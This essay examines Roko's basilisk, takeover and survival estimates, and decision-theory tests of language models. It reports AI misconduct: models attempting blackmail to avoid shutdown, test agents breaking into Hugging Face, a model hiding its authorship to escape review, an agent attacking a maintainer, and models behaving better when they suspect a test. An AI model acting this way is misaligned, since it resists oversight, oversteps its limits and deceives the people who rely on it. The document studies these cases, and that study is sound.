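A billionth of the reachable universe is still an enormous amount. One commenter on Greenblatt's post supposed that sparing the Earth would lose the AI one galaxy. The commenter pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that valued the Earth's people at a hundredth of a galaxy would take the galaxy, even if it already owned a billion others. Another commenter estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could do about 10³⁹ calculations in a second, which would take all the world's present computers three billion years.

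Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people however rich it turned out to be, much as even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Unlike the buyer of peaches, such an AI would spare humanity. The commenter thought this kind of caring described humans well but didn't fit an AI trained by rewarding results. Humans are the only highly intelligent species so far, so their example is some evidence for Greenblatt's view, but not much.

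An AI that cared about humans in some way also might not keep the existing ones. Another reader noted that people who like animals are sometimes content with a plush toy, and an AI might likewise prefer an imitation of humanity that used fewer resources. Greenblatt lists other ways a small motive could fail. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal, it might be racing against rivals, or it might never get round to something it cared so little about.

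He nonetheless puts the chance that small motives exist and are strong enough at around 70%. His original estimates, all of which assume that misaligned AIs have taken over, were these:

| Cause of death | Number of deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to it | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
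| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

Combining these estimates, he expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of extinction at about 25%. After further thought, he raised the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%. He also saw a 35% chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough about keeping people alive to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on it. He counted more on bargains with other civilisations to keep people alive.

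He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the exact percentages don't deserve much trust. He and Soares disagree about how many people would live, but both consider competition for resources and power a bigger danger than malice. Neither expects the AI to check who had helped it, so a slightly kind AI that put people in shelters would presumably also let in those who had never thought about it.

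### What would make an AI hostile?

The most direct route to a hostile AI is for someone to build one on purpose. A dictator might want a machine that punished disloyalty, or someone who feared the basilisk might build it hoping to be spared. Such an AI could single out people who hadn't helped, because its makers could choose whom it punished. But they would have to keep control of the design long enough to get exactly the cruelty they wanted, which is also an alignment problem.

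Training could produce hostility by mistake. Suppose developers reward an AI for catching and fining cheats in a simulated market. They want less cheating, but the AI might come to value fining people for its own sake. It could later look for free riders in the real world and decide that a woman who anticipated it but contributed nothing was one. It would punish her because it wanted to, so the objection that punishment gains the AI nothing wouldn't apply, and a policy of refusing threats wouldn't deter it. Greenblatt agrees that an AI could acquire odd preferences about humans because they are so prominent in its training. He thinks this is unlikely to account for many deaths, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive.

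An AI might also learn resentment from human writing, which contains a lot of it. People usually resent someone for something that person did. An AI that felt wronged would be more likely to blame the engineers who had altered it, or the people who had tried to switch it off, than to blame a stranger who had not donated. Many of the people who had the most contact with it would be its helpers.

Conflict can lead an AI to treat people cruelly even if it doesn't hate them. Christiano thinks war between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that grows a few days faster than its rivals could end up with a much larger share of everything. He adds that weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down, and carry out the threats. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might also hurt people as a threat against someone else who cares about them, perhaps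 because another system pays it to. He expects this would probably be worse than death for the victims.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that a strategy can be the best one in advance and still lead to war, so being clever wouldn't necessarily prevent such conflicts. But the people who suffered would be those whose suffering was useful at the time, whether or not they had helped to build either side.

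### Choosing a default without evidence

Someone with no idea which default is right might give every possibility the same probability. Her answer would then depend on how she divides up the possibilities, and could change without her learning anything about AI. If she considers kindness, hostility and indifference, each gets one third. If she asks only whether the AI will be kind, kindness gets a half. If she splits hostility into deliberate design, punitive training and resentment, she has five possibilities, and hostility gets three fifths.

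A commenter on the exchange between Christiano and Soares defended starting from a 50% chance that a powerful AI will be kind. The commenter argued that it would be silly to give a 50% chance to random aliens eating ice cream, because only a species that happens to like ice cream would think to ask, but any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether it will be kind. That is a fair reason to take the question seriously, but it doesn't justify the 50%. It is equally natural to ask whether the AI will be hostile or indifferent, and all three outcomes can't each have a 50% chance.

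Very few of the goals an agent could have mention people, which seems to favour indifference as the default, but nobody will build an AI by picking a goal at random. One of Greenblatt's readers objected that treating every possible mind as equally likely is only one way of assigning probabilities, and an unrealistic one, since developers are trying to build minds like their own. Another answered that developers grow AIs through a process they don't fully understand, steering the outward behaviour and hoping that the right motives come with it. Motives that produce the desired behaviour at first can lead to different behaviour later. People's taste for sugar and fat, for example, evolved because it helped them survive, but it later led them to invent ice cream.

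Past events can also suggest a default expectation. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collects *reference classes*, groups of cases similar enough to suggest how often something happens, for the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI. He acknowledges that such an AI would be in a real sense unprecedented. The choice of class therefore matters as much as the earlier choice of possibilities, because different classes suggest different defaults. New machines have mostly been indifferent to their makers, stronger groups have often displaced weaker ones, and children usually grow up fond of their parents.

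How developers select and train AIs is better evidence than any of these, though it doesn't settle the matter. It gives some support to kindness, because companies want products that treat customers well and train them on human language, which contains a good deal of niceness. It also gives some support to indifference, because an AI can learn to behave well in order to be rewarded. It gives much less support to the hostility the basilisk requires, because no company has an obvious commercial reason to reward an AI for holding people's past inaction against them. Competition won't necessarily produce AIs with the right decision theory for an acausal threat either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even if acausal theories maximise expected utility by their own standard, agents that follow them won't necessarily gain more resources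 than others.

It therefore makes sense for an anticipator to separate how an AI would treat people in general from whether it would treat her differently because she hadn't helped. The first is very uncertain, and reasonable estimates range from a comfortable life to extinction. On the second, indifference is the more reasonable default, since almost all the ways an AI could come to treat people kindly, neglect them or kill them don't depend on whether they helped. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of an AI that kills people whether or not they helped, and a 0.1% chance of one that punishes only those who didn't. If she loses 1 unit of wellbeing by helping and would lose 100 by being punished, helping saves her only 0.1 units on average, which is less than she loses by doing it. The 30% chance should worry her a great deal, but it gives her no reason to help.

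## What do present AI systems show about how a future one might reason and act?

Nobody can observe the AI these arguments describe, but researchers can test the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and watch what the models do as *agents*, carrying out tasks with little supervision. This evidence bears on whether an AI would reason acausally and whether it would punish or favour people for their past actions.

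### Answers to Newcomb's problem

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, found that seven leading models took only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers lean toward taking both boxes, which was the most common answer in a 2020 survey, at about 39%.

The test then changed the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box now yields 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, on average. Taking both yields 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. CDT, EDT and FDT therefore all recommend taking both boxes. Only two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both. Grok did the same calculation as DeepSeek, got the same result, and still took one box.

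The post suggests that Grok was acting on principle, but none of these theories supports its choice unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. A simpler explanation is that Grok gave a familiar answer to a famous puzzle, "take one box", even though the numbers no longer supported it. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an earlier informal test, warned that the reasons an AI gives may not be its actual reasons.

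### What DTBench measures

DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on problems like Newcomb's, is a more careful test. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and others published it in December 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts 537 questions, most of which Oesterheld wrote. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers. Some ask, for example, what a follower of CDT would do in a given case. A second specialist checked all the answers. Random guessing would get 40% right. The other 130 questions ask what the model itself would recommend.

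The 2024 study found that models with better scores on the first group of questions were more likely to take one box, as were models that did better on general tests of ability. Scores on the questions have since risen so far that they barely separate the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right.

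More capable models still tend to prefer EDT's answers to CDT's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* quotes the same finding from tests by Anthropic, which makes Claude, on Claude Opus 4.7. The correlation between capability and this preference is about 0.8 across all developers, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody knows the cause. All models might lean equally toward EDT, with the more capable ones better at working out what it recommends, though general ability still predicts a model's preference after allowing for how well it understands the particular problem. Another suggestion is that Anthropic trains its models on more text influenced by LessWrong, and other companies then train theirs on Claude's output.

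A model can correctly identify what EDT recommends without agreeing with it. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.7, reports that Claude Mythos got nearly all the factual questions right but was far from endorsing all of EDT's answers. The review also notes that Opus 4.7 says no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. Opus 4.7 might prefer FDT, which nearly always agrees with EDT on these questions, but that wouldn't explain most of the cases where it doesn't fully side with EDT. One of the dataset's developers looked at 17 such questions and thought that EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13.

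Some questions also measure more than a preference between theories. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to behave more as CDT recommends, and the model being tested has to decide whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as a CDT answer, but it may only reflect a judgment that she didn't need a warning.

DTBench provides even less evidence about punishment, since only an updateless AI might punish someone it already knows didn't help. Problems like Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging can distinguish an updateless agent from one that follows ordinary EDT, but DTBench has only a few such questions. Its developers tentatively plan to add more. For now, a model could agree with EDT on nearly every question and still have no inclination to punish anyone for not having helped.

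When asked which decision theory they prefer, models usually choose FDT or UDT, which are updateless. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 trials out of 100. Yet in another test, Fable said it would take both boxes in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem. It chose one box only when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. FDT recommends one box with either prompt, so Fable's stated preference for FDT did not determine even what it said it would do.

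### Playing against a similar agent

A model's choices in a game are better evidence of the rule it follows. In the main experiment in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, nine models played single-round prisoner's dilemmas. The instructions gave a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was to the model, and each model chose ten times at each score. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time.

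Six models always defected at a score of 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, typically reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its choices, but its cooperation fell to zero as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every score.

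The score above which cooperating is better depends on how a model interprets similarity. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both players get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Let s be the chance that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating then yields 2s on average, and defecting yields s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better when s is above 75%. But the models more often assumed that a player who wasn't copying them would defect. In that case, cooperating still yields 2s but defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%.

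The AI systems' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and seldom mentioned the total for both players, even when they cooperated. When the players were very similar, up to 96% of the explanations included the idea that two similar reasoners will choose alike. This fits Nate Soares's point that agents can cooperate acausally without being kind. Cooperation was also harder with more than two players, and an AI setting a policy toward thousands of past people would face a much larger group.

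The models were not good at judging whether a similarity score was meaningful. Changing the test that produced the score had little effect on how much they cooperated, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity for themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated themselves as very similar to it.

According to one objection, an AI gains nothing by punishing people whose beliefs didn't depend on what it would really do. The objection is weaker if the AI can misjudge this, because an anticipator is protected only if the AI realises that her beliefs didn't depend on its actions. An updateless AI that overestimated how much her reasoning resembled its own could wrongly conclude that punishing people like her was a good policy.

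### Training can change a model's decision theory

If more capable models kept moving toward the same decision theory, people anticipating a future AI would have a better chance of guessing which theory it would follow. But training can also push a model toward CDT, even when it plays against copies of itself.

Suppose a model makes 16 separate attempts at a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. The trainer scores each attempt by its average payoff against the other 15. If 12 attempts cooperate and 4 defect, each cooperator scores (11 × 1 − 4 × 1)/15, or about 0.47, and each defector scores (12 × 2 + 3 × 0)/15 = 1.6. The average is 0.75, so training that favours above-average attempts makes the model defect more often. This continues until every copy defects and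 gets 0, although each would get 1 if they all cooperated.

After training of this kind, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's preference questions, 24 of its answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. Commercial training is unlikely to use this exact game, and the shift toward CDT may be much smaller in more varied settings. But the experiment shows that the present trend toward EDT could reverse for reasons unrelated to which theory is right.

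Developers might prefer their AIs to follow CDT. Some AI safety proposals use several agents to police one another, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that agents able to reason their way out of mutual defection could collude against their overseers. Developers who took that warning seriously would have a reason to train out the kind of reasoning that acausal threats require.

### Blackmail to avoid being switched off

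Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

These models showed that they could threaten a person, but the threat was an ordinary causal one, because the executive could read it and cancel the shutdown. Even a follower of CDT might have a reason to send it. The basilisk depends on an AI carrying out a threat when doing so can no longer achieve anything. The figures count attempts at blackmail and don't measure whether a model would do this by exposing the affair after its threat had failed.

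Real incidents also suggest that AI systems act on present goals. In July 2026, agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 says that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Studies of its internal workings suggest that it recognises these actions as transgressions as it takes them. In another case, Claude tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

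An agent with motives like these can be dangerous to anyone who gets in its way, including people who helped build it. It does not need to find out who supported AI ten years ago.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer

A case from February 2026 looks more like punishment for past conduct. An AI agent submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a charting library that volunteers maintain. A volunteer closed the submission because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent then published a blog post attacking him and accusing him of prejudice.

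Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, treats the agent's reply linking to the post as a sign of considerable autonomy. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, more cautiously writes that the agent "apparently" published the post. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* calls the post retaliation.

That description fits the sequence of events, but it doesn't establish the motive. A public attack could have served a present goal, since the volunteer could still have reopened the request and other volunteers might have hesitated before rejecting the agent's work. The person who set up the agent and gave it the persona of a crustacean may also have influenced how it responded to rejection.

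Even if the agent had something like a grudge, it was against a person who had turned it down directly. An anticipator has only failed to help an AI that didn't exist. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the expectation that a resentful AI would first target the people who deal with it.

Favouritism would be easier to test. Researchers could send a model the same request from two users, one who says she campaigns for faster AI development and one who says she campaigns to stop it, and compare the help each gets. A difference might only mean that the model was flattering users who seemed friendly. To check this, researchers could ask it to choose between two equally qualified job applicants with opposite views on AI, neither of whom was part of the conversation. If it consistently chose the supporter, flattery would be a less likely explanation.

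### Tests, characters and familiar stories

Models often realise that they are being tested. Anthropic reports significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, which doesn't always mention it in its written reasoning. Such awareness can greatly affect behaviour. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 was prompted to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in about 55% of the trials where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. A model that behaves well in a later version of the scenario may therefore have improved, or may only have become better at recognising the test.

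Developers also train models to play a particular character. Anthropic, for example, tries to make Claude an assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement of values. If Claude says it would never torture someone for failing to help it, it is saying what Anthropic trained such a character to say. The answer might also be true, but alone it is poor evidence about how an AI with different training would act.

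Models' responses to Roko's basilisk are also hard to interpret, because models learn partly from public web pages, where people have been retelling the argument since 2010. A chatbot that threatens unbelievers may be repeating the story, just as one that dismisses the threat may be repeating the standard objections. A useful test would need an unfamiliar case in which the usual answer is wrong, as taking one box is in the $1,001 version of Newcomb's problem.

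The argument describes an AI so secure that it gains nothing further from how it treats people, and no present model is in that position. Today's models work for people who can retrain them or switch them off, so almost anything they do to a person might serve some present purpose. Researchers could tell a model that it rules the world and ask how it would treat those who never helped, but a model that believed this because a prompt said so would be a poor stand-in for a superintelligence.

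## Is it dangerous to learn about the argument?

Many versions of the basilisk story warn that reading it is harmful. The warning could mean that a future AI might punish a reader it would have spared if she had never heard the argument. It could also mean that the argument hurts her now, by frightening her or leading her into bad decisions. This second harm, unlike the first, can happen even if the argument doesn't work.

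### Does knowing the argument make someone a target?

*Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja*, a retelling of the argument in the Croatian tabloid 24sata, says that its readers became targets by reading it and that there is no way back. But the article would say the same thing whether or not any AI was ever going to punish anyone, so a reader who believes it gives an AI no reason to follow through. The argument requires the reader to have detailed knowledge of the AI, and the article provides only the outline of a threat.

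An AI with a cruder rule might punish people regardless of how much they knew. Someone could build a machine that punishes everyone who ever read about the basilisk and didn't help, even if they had only read a tabloid article. But the many-gods objection applies here too, since another machine might punish people for never taking an interest in AI, and then reading the article would protect them.

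The amount she could lose by learning the argument is also limited. In the example with four numbers, suppose the AI would leave her alone if she had never heard the argument. Once she has heard it, she can help and lose 1, or refuse and lose 100c on average, where c is the chance that the AI exists and punishes her. If she picks the better option, learning the argument lowers her expected payoff by the smaller of 1 and 100c, which is never more than 1, however terrible the punishment is. This limit is less comforting if helping means giving up everything she has, or if she can't be sure the AI would count her help as enough. The calculation also leaves out any fear she feels, which could be worse for her than helping.

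### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied to Roko on 24 July 2010, the day after the post appeared. He called Roko an idiot and wrote much of the reply in capital letters. He said he was banning the post so that it would not give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic from the site. The ban lasted about five years and had ended by October 2015.

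He feared an *information hazard*, which is information that can cause harm by spreading. LessWrong's examples include specifications for dangerous technologies, which let one person harm many others, and things that trigger an anxiety disorder, which harm the person who comes across them. A frightening idea can harm someone even if it is false, whereas specifications are dangerous only if they are correct.

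The name "Roko's basilisk" comes from an extreme fictional case of harmful information. The basilisk of legend is a reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford borrowed the word for his 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", in which certain images kill anyone who sees them and a man called Robbo paints one on a wall as an act of terrorism. Yudkowsky later compared posting Roko's argument to painting such pictures in public. The comparison fits someone who believes the argument works, as Roko apparently did.

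### Why Yudkowsky deleted the post

Many readers took the deletion as proof that Yudkowsky thought Roko was right. He later wrote on Reddit that it had never occurred to him that an AI following CEV would torture people. He said he had yelled because he was shocked that Roko, who believed he had invented an idea that would get people tortured, had promptly posted it on the public internet. He also said it was a mistake not to state clearly that he rejected Roko's version.

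He had automatically generalised from Roko's scenario to a class of similar ones, and worried that somebody might find a variant that avoided the obvious objections. He thought reading any of them could do people no good, so he considered their probability of being true irrelevant. He also held that experts shouldn't discuss such ideas at all, even to explain why one fails, because someone clever might repair it.

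This isn't a good argument, because deleting the post and banning the topic did harm. Anyone who was already frightened could no longer read or ask on LessWrong why Roko's argument fails, and the site's users couldn't explain what they thought of it. A commenter on LessWrong's account adds that people who keep an idea secret assume nobody else will think of it. Armstrong had published a post about acausal blackmail four months before Roko's, so others were already close to the idea.

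Rob Bensinger, who wrote about the episode in 2015, thought the angry public reply was a mistake whether or not the argument could be made dangerous. If someone might have repaired the argument, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in a public thread. If nobody could, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to take care with real hazards.

### How the ban spread the story

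A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the incident to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, inferring from Yudkowsky's comments that the site's users accepted the argument. The passage grew into a separate article. Because LessWrong users couldn't discuss the topic on the site, RationalWiki remained the main source for several years. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate* ran an article calling it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video. Elon Musk thought of the same pun in 2018, which led to their romance.

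People often call this the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The episode is weaker evidence for a general rule than it appears, because people don't hear about suppression that works. One LessWrong commenter cited a Reddit technology forum where a program removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's method was unusually conspicuous, since he announced the ban in the same comment where he shouted at the author. LessWrong's account quotes advice from a paper on information hazards to act, in many cases, as though the hazard didn't exist.

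### Did LessWrong users believe it?

The *Slate* article said that at least some LessWrong members held all the beliefs on which the basilisk argument depends. According to LessWrong's account, neither *Slate* nor the other outlets that made such claims had cited any evidence apart from the moderation. Most commenters in 2010 rejected Roko's argument, and Gwern, a prominent user, later wrote that only a few members seemed to take it very seriously.

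The best figures on acceptance of Roko's argument come from a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong, many of whom no longer read the site regularly. Of the 1,469 who answered a question about whether the argument was correct, 1,055 (71.8%) said no, 339 (23.1%) said it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 75 (5.1%) said yes without qualification.

Even 5% may be too high. Surveys usually find a few per cent of people willing to agree with almost anything, and eight people who called the argument correct had also said they didn't know what it was. But believers might have hidden their views or skipped the questions, although only about eight people seem to have skipped the whole section. The survey came six years after the post, so it can't show how many people believed the argument in 2010, and anyone badly frightened by it then might have left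 before the survey. The results do contradict the myth that LessWrong users generally accepted the argument, at least for 2016.

The survey also asked whether thought experiments like the basilisk were dangerous. About 53% of respondents said no, about 13% saw a danger connected with decision theory, and nearly 17% thought the danger was that everyone involved would look foolish. Only about half of those who called Roko's argument correct saw a decision-theoretic danger, so probably not all of them expected punishment.

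### Who has it frightened?

The earliest evidence of distress is Roko's report that an unnamed person at the Singularity Institute had nightmares. The report is second-hand, and Roko was using it to argue that the threat could motivate people. It is plausible, but it concerns one person who worked among people who discussed such ideas every day.

In the 2016 survey, 331 people, about a fifth of those who answered, said they had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. More than half of them added that they worry about everything.

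| Longest time spent worrying | People |
|---|---|
| None | 714 |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 |
| A day to a week | 80 |
| A month or more | 13 |

These answers don't quite agree with the previous ones, since 804 people reported some worry here but only 331 had reported any anxiety. Some may have counted a minute spent thinking about the problem as a minute of worry. That is less likely to explain the answers of the 93 people, about 6% of those who answered, who had worried for at least a day, including four who said they had worried for years.

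At most 75 of the 331 anxious people can have been among those who simply called the argument correct, so the anxiety also extended well beyond those who believed it. *Slate* had quoted a friend of the author's who suggested that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". In the survey, autistic people were more likely than others to have felt anxious about it, but people with anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, were much more likely still. The respondents were volunteers reporting on themselves, so this pattern is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that the argument is hardest on people who already struggle to dismiss a frightening thought.

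It is less clear whether fear changed what people did. Critics have accused the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of profiting from the basilisk. People who believed the argument and people who had ever worried about it were each about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. But someone who worries about the basilisk is probably also worried about AI in general, which is reason enough to donate. Believers gave roughly $6,600 in all, about 5% of the total, which matches their share of the respondents. Among people who had worried about the basilisk, the most common donation was $10, much less than one would expect from someone trying to avoid endless torture.

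### A religious fear in a secular community

People's fear of an argument they don't believe is easier to understand if the argument resembles something they have already learned to fear. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Beth Singler studied the reaction on LessWrong as a case of *implicit religion*, in which commitments outside any recognised religion take a religious form. She traced how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments and examined how people came to expect the Singularity to be a being that acts. She found this significant because the community aimed to perfect human rationality and derided religion.

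The basilisk resembles religion in having a judge, a hell and a demand for sacrifice, and people who left a church because they disliked those ideas might be alarmed to meet them again in the language of decision theory. But the resemblance doesn't establish how many people believed in the basilisk or acted on that belief. It also doesn't count against the argument's logic, which has to be refuted on other grounds.

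### The Zizians

The most serious claims about the basilisk's influence involve a small group that outsiders call Zizians, after Jack "Ziz" LaSota. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that investigators had linked the group to six deaths, including those of a California landlord and a US border agent. Seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states, and none of their cases had gone to trial. *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026) reports that prosecutors have not charged LaSota over the deaths. LaSota has pleaded not guilty in a federal case about illegal possession of guns and ammunition.

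The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted a blog post in which LaSota described coming to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, all unfriendly AIs would form a coalition and torture her until the end of the universe. That threat is almost the reverse of Roko's, which is against people who do too little. Someone who feared LaSota's coalition would have a reason to stop trying, and it is hard to see how that fear would lead to an attack on a landlord or a border agent.

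The post is good evidence that this kind of reasoning influenced LaSota, but it doesn't show that the basilisk caused any of the violence. The court papers that The Independent describes deal with guns, drugs, trespassing and one defendant's complaints about informers and lying police. According to the article, members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and gender identity as well as AI, so even if ideology played a part, the basilisk is only one of several beliefs that could have contributed. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, blamed a broader way of thinking. She told the *Times* that believing AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody is already part of the way to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

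### Are people polite to chatbots out of fear?

The argument might also have a milder influence on how people talk to chatbots. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey by its publisher, Future, of 510 people in the United States and 518 in Britain. About 70% of those who used AI were polite to it. Of these polite users, 18% in the United States and 17% in Britain said it was in case of an AI uprising.

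In its summary, TechRadar says that 12% of respondents gave this reason, but that figure applies only to people who use AI. About 60 people gave it, or 6% of the whole sample. In both countries, the shares who chose "it's nice" and "the uprising" add up to 100%, which suggests that polite users were offered only those two answers. Some of the 60 may have chosen "the uprising" because it was funnier.

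Talker Research got a much higher figure from a different question. In its June 2024 poll of 2,000 Americans, 39% thought that our past behaviour toward AI would one day "be taken into account somehow". That wording could cover anything from a grudge to better personal recommendations. The respondents were volunteers from online panels who received small rewards, so they may not represent Americans in general. Asked for their reasons, 68% of users who were polite to AI said it was just their way.

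Neither survey asked about the basilisk, and being polite to a chatbot is different from helping to create a future AI. A person who says "please" because a later AI might read the transcript is worried about an ordinary record of how she treated an existing machine. She may also want to influence the reply. Ana Riabova of the training company TripleTen says in Scripps News that a user's tone changes what an AI system produces.

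### The basilisk in public debate

By 2026, people mentioned the argument mostly to comment on those who take AI seriously. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, from July, quotes Carl Brown of the channel Internet of Bugs, who presents the basilisk as one of the powers people attribute to a future super-AI and calls the belief "unhinged".

Using the argument this way makes other concerns about AI look sillier by association. LessWrong's account links this to Peter Hurford's idea that people have a limited number of "weirdness points", so promoting several strange ideas at once makes each less persuasive. The blogger Ozy Frantz replied that looking weird can also attract an audience open to unusual ideas. Either way, the association is a poor guide to whether the other concerns are justified. Yudkowsky rejects the basilisk but is among the people most worried about superintelligence,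 for reasons that don't depend on an AI that punishes non-donors.

Albert Burneko makes a different criticism in *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 2026), a response to two Anthropic engineers who had written in September that AI might kill everyone. One of them put the chance above 10% within a decade. Burneko thinks most people in the industry who say such things want the public to accept AI as inevitable and to ask only how to build it, not whether to. He sees the same trick in the basilisk, which treats the future as fixed and encourages people to give up on deciding it together.

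His claim about the industry's motives is speculative, and he concedes that the engineers may believe what they say. One of the two engineers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned. The piece fails as a criticism of Roko, because Roko was arguing against building the AI. But it is a fair objection to retellings in which the AI is certain to arrive. Telling people who fear a punishing AI that it will arrive regardless makes refusing to help look pointless, and could persuade enough of them to help build it that it does arrive.
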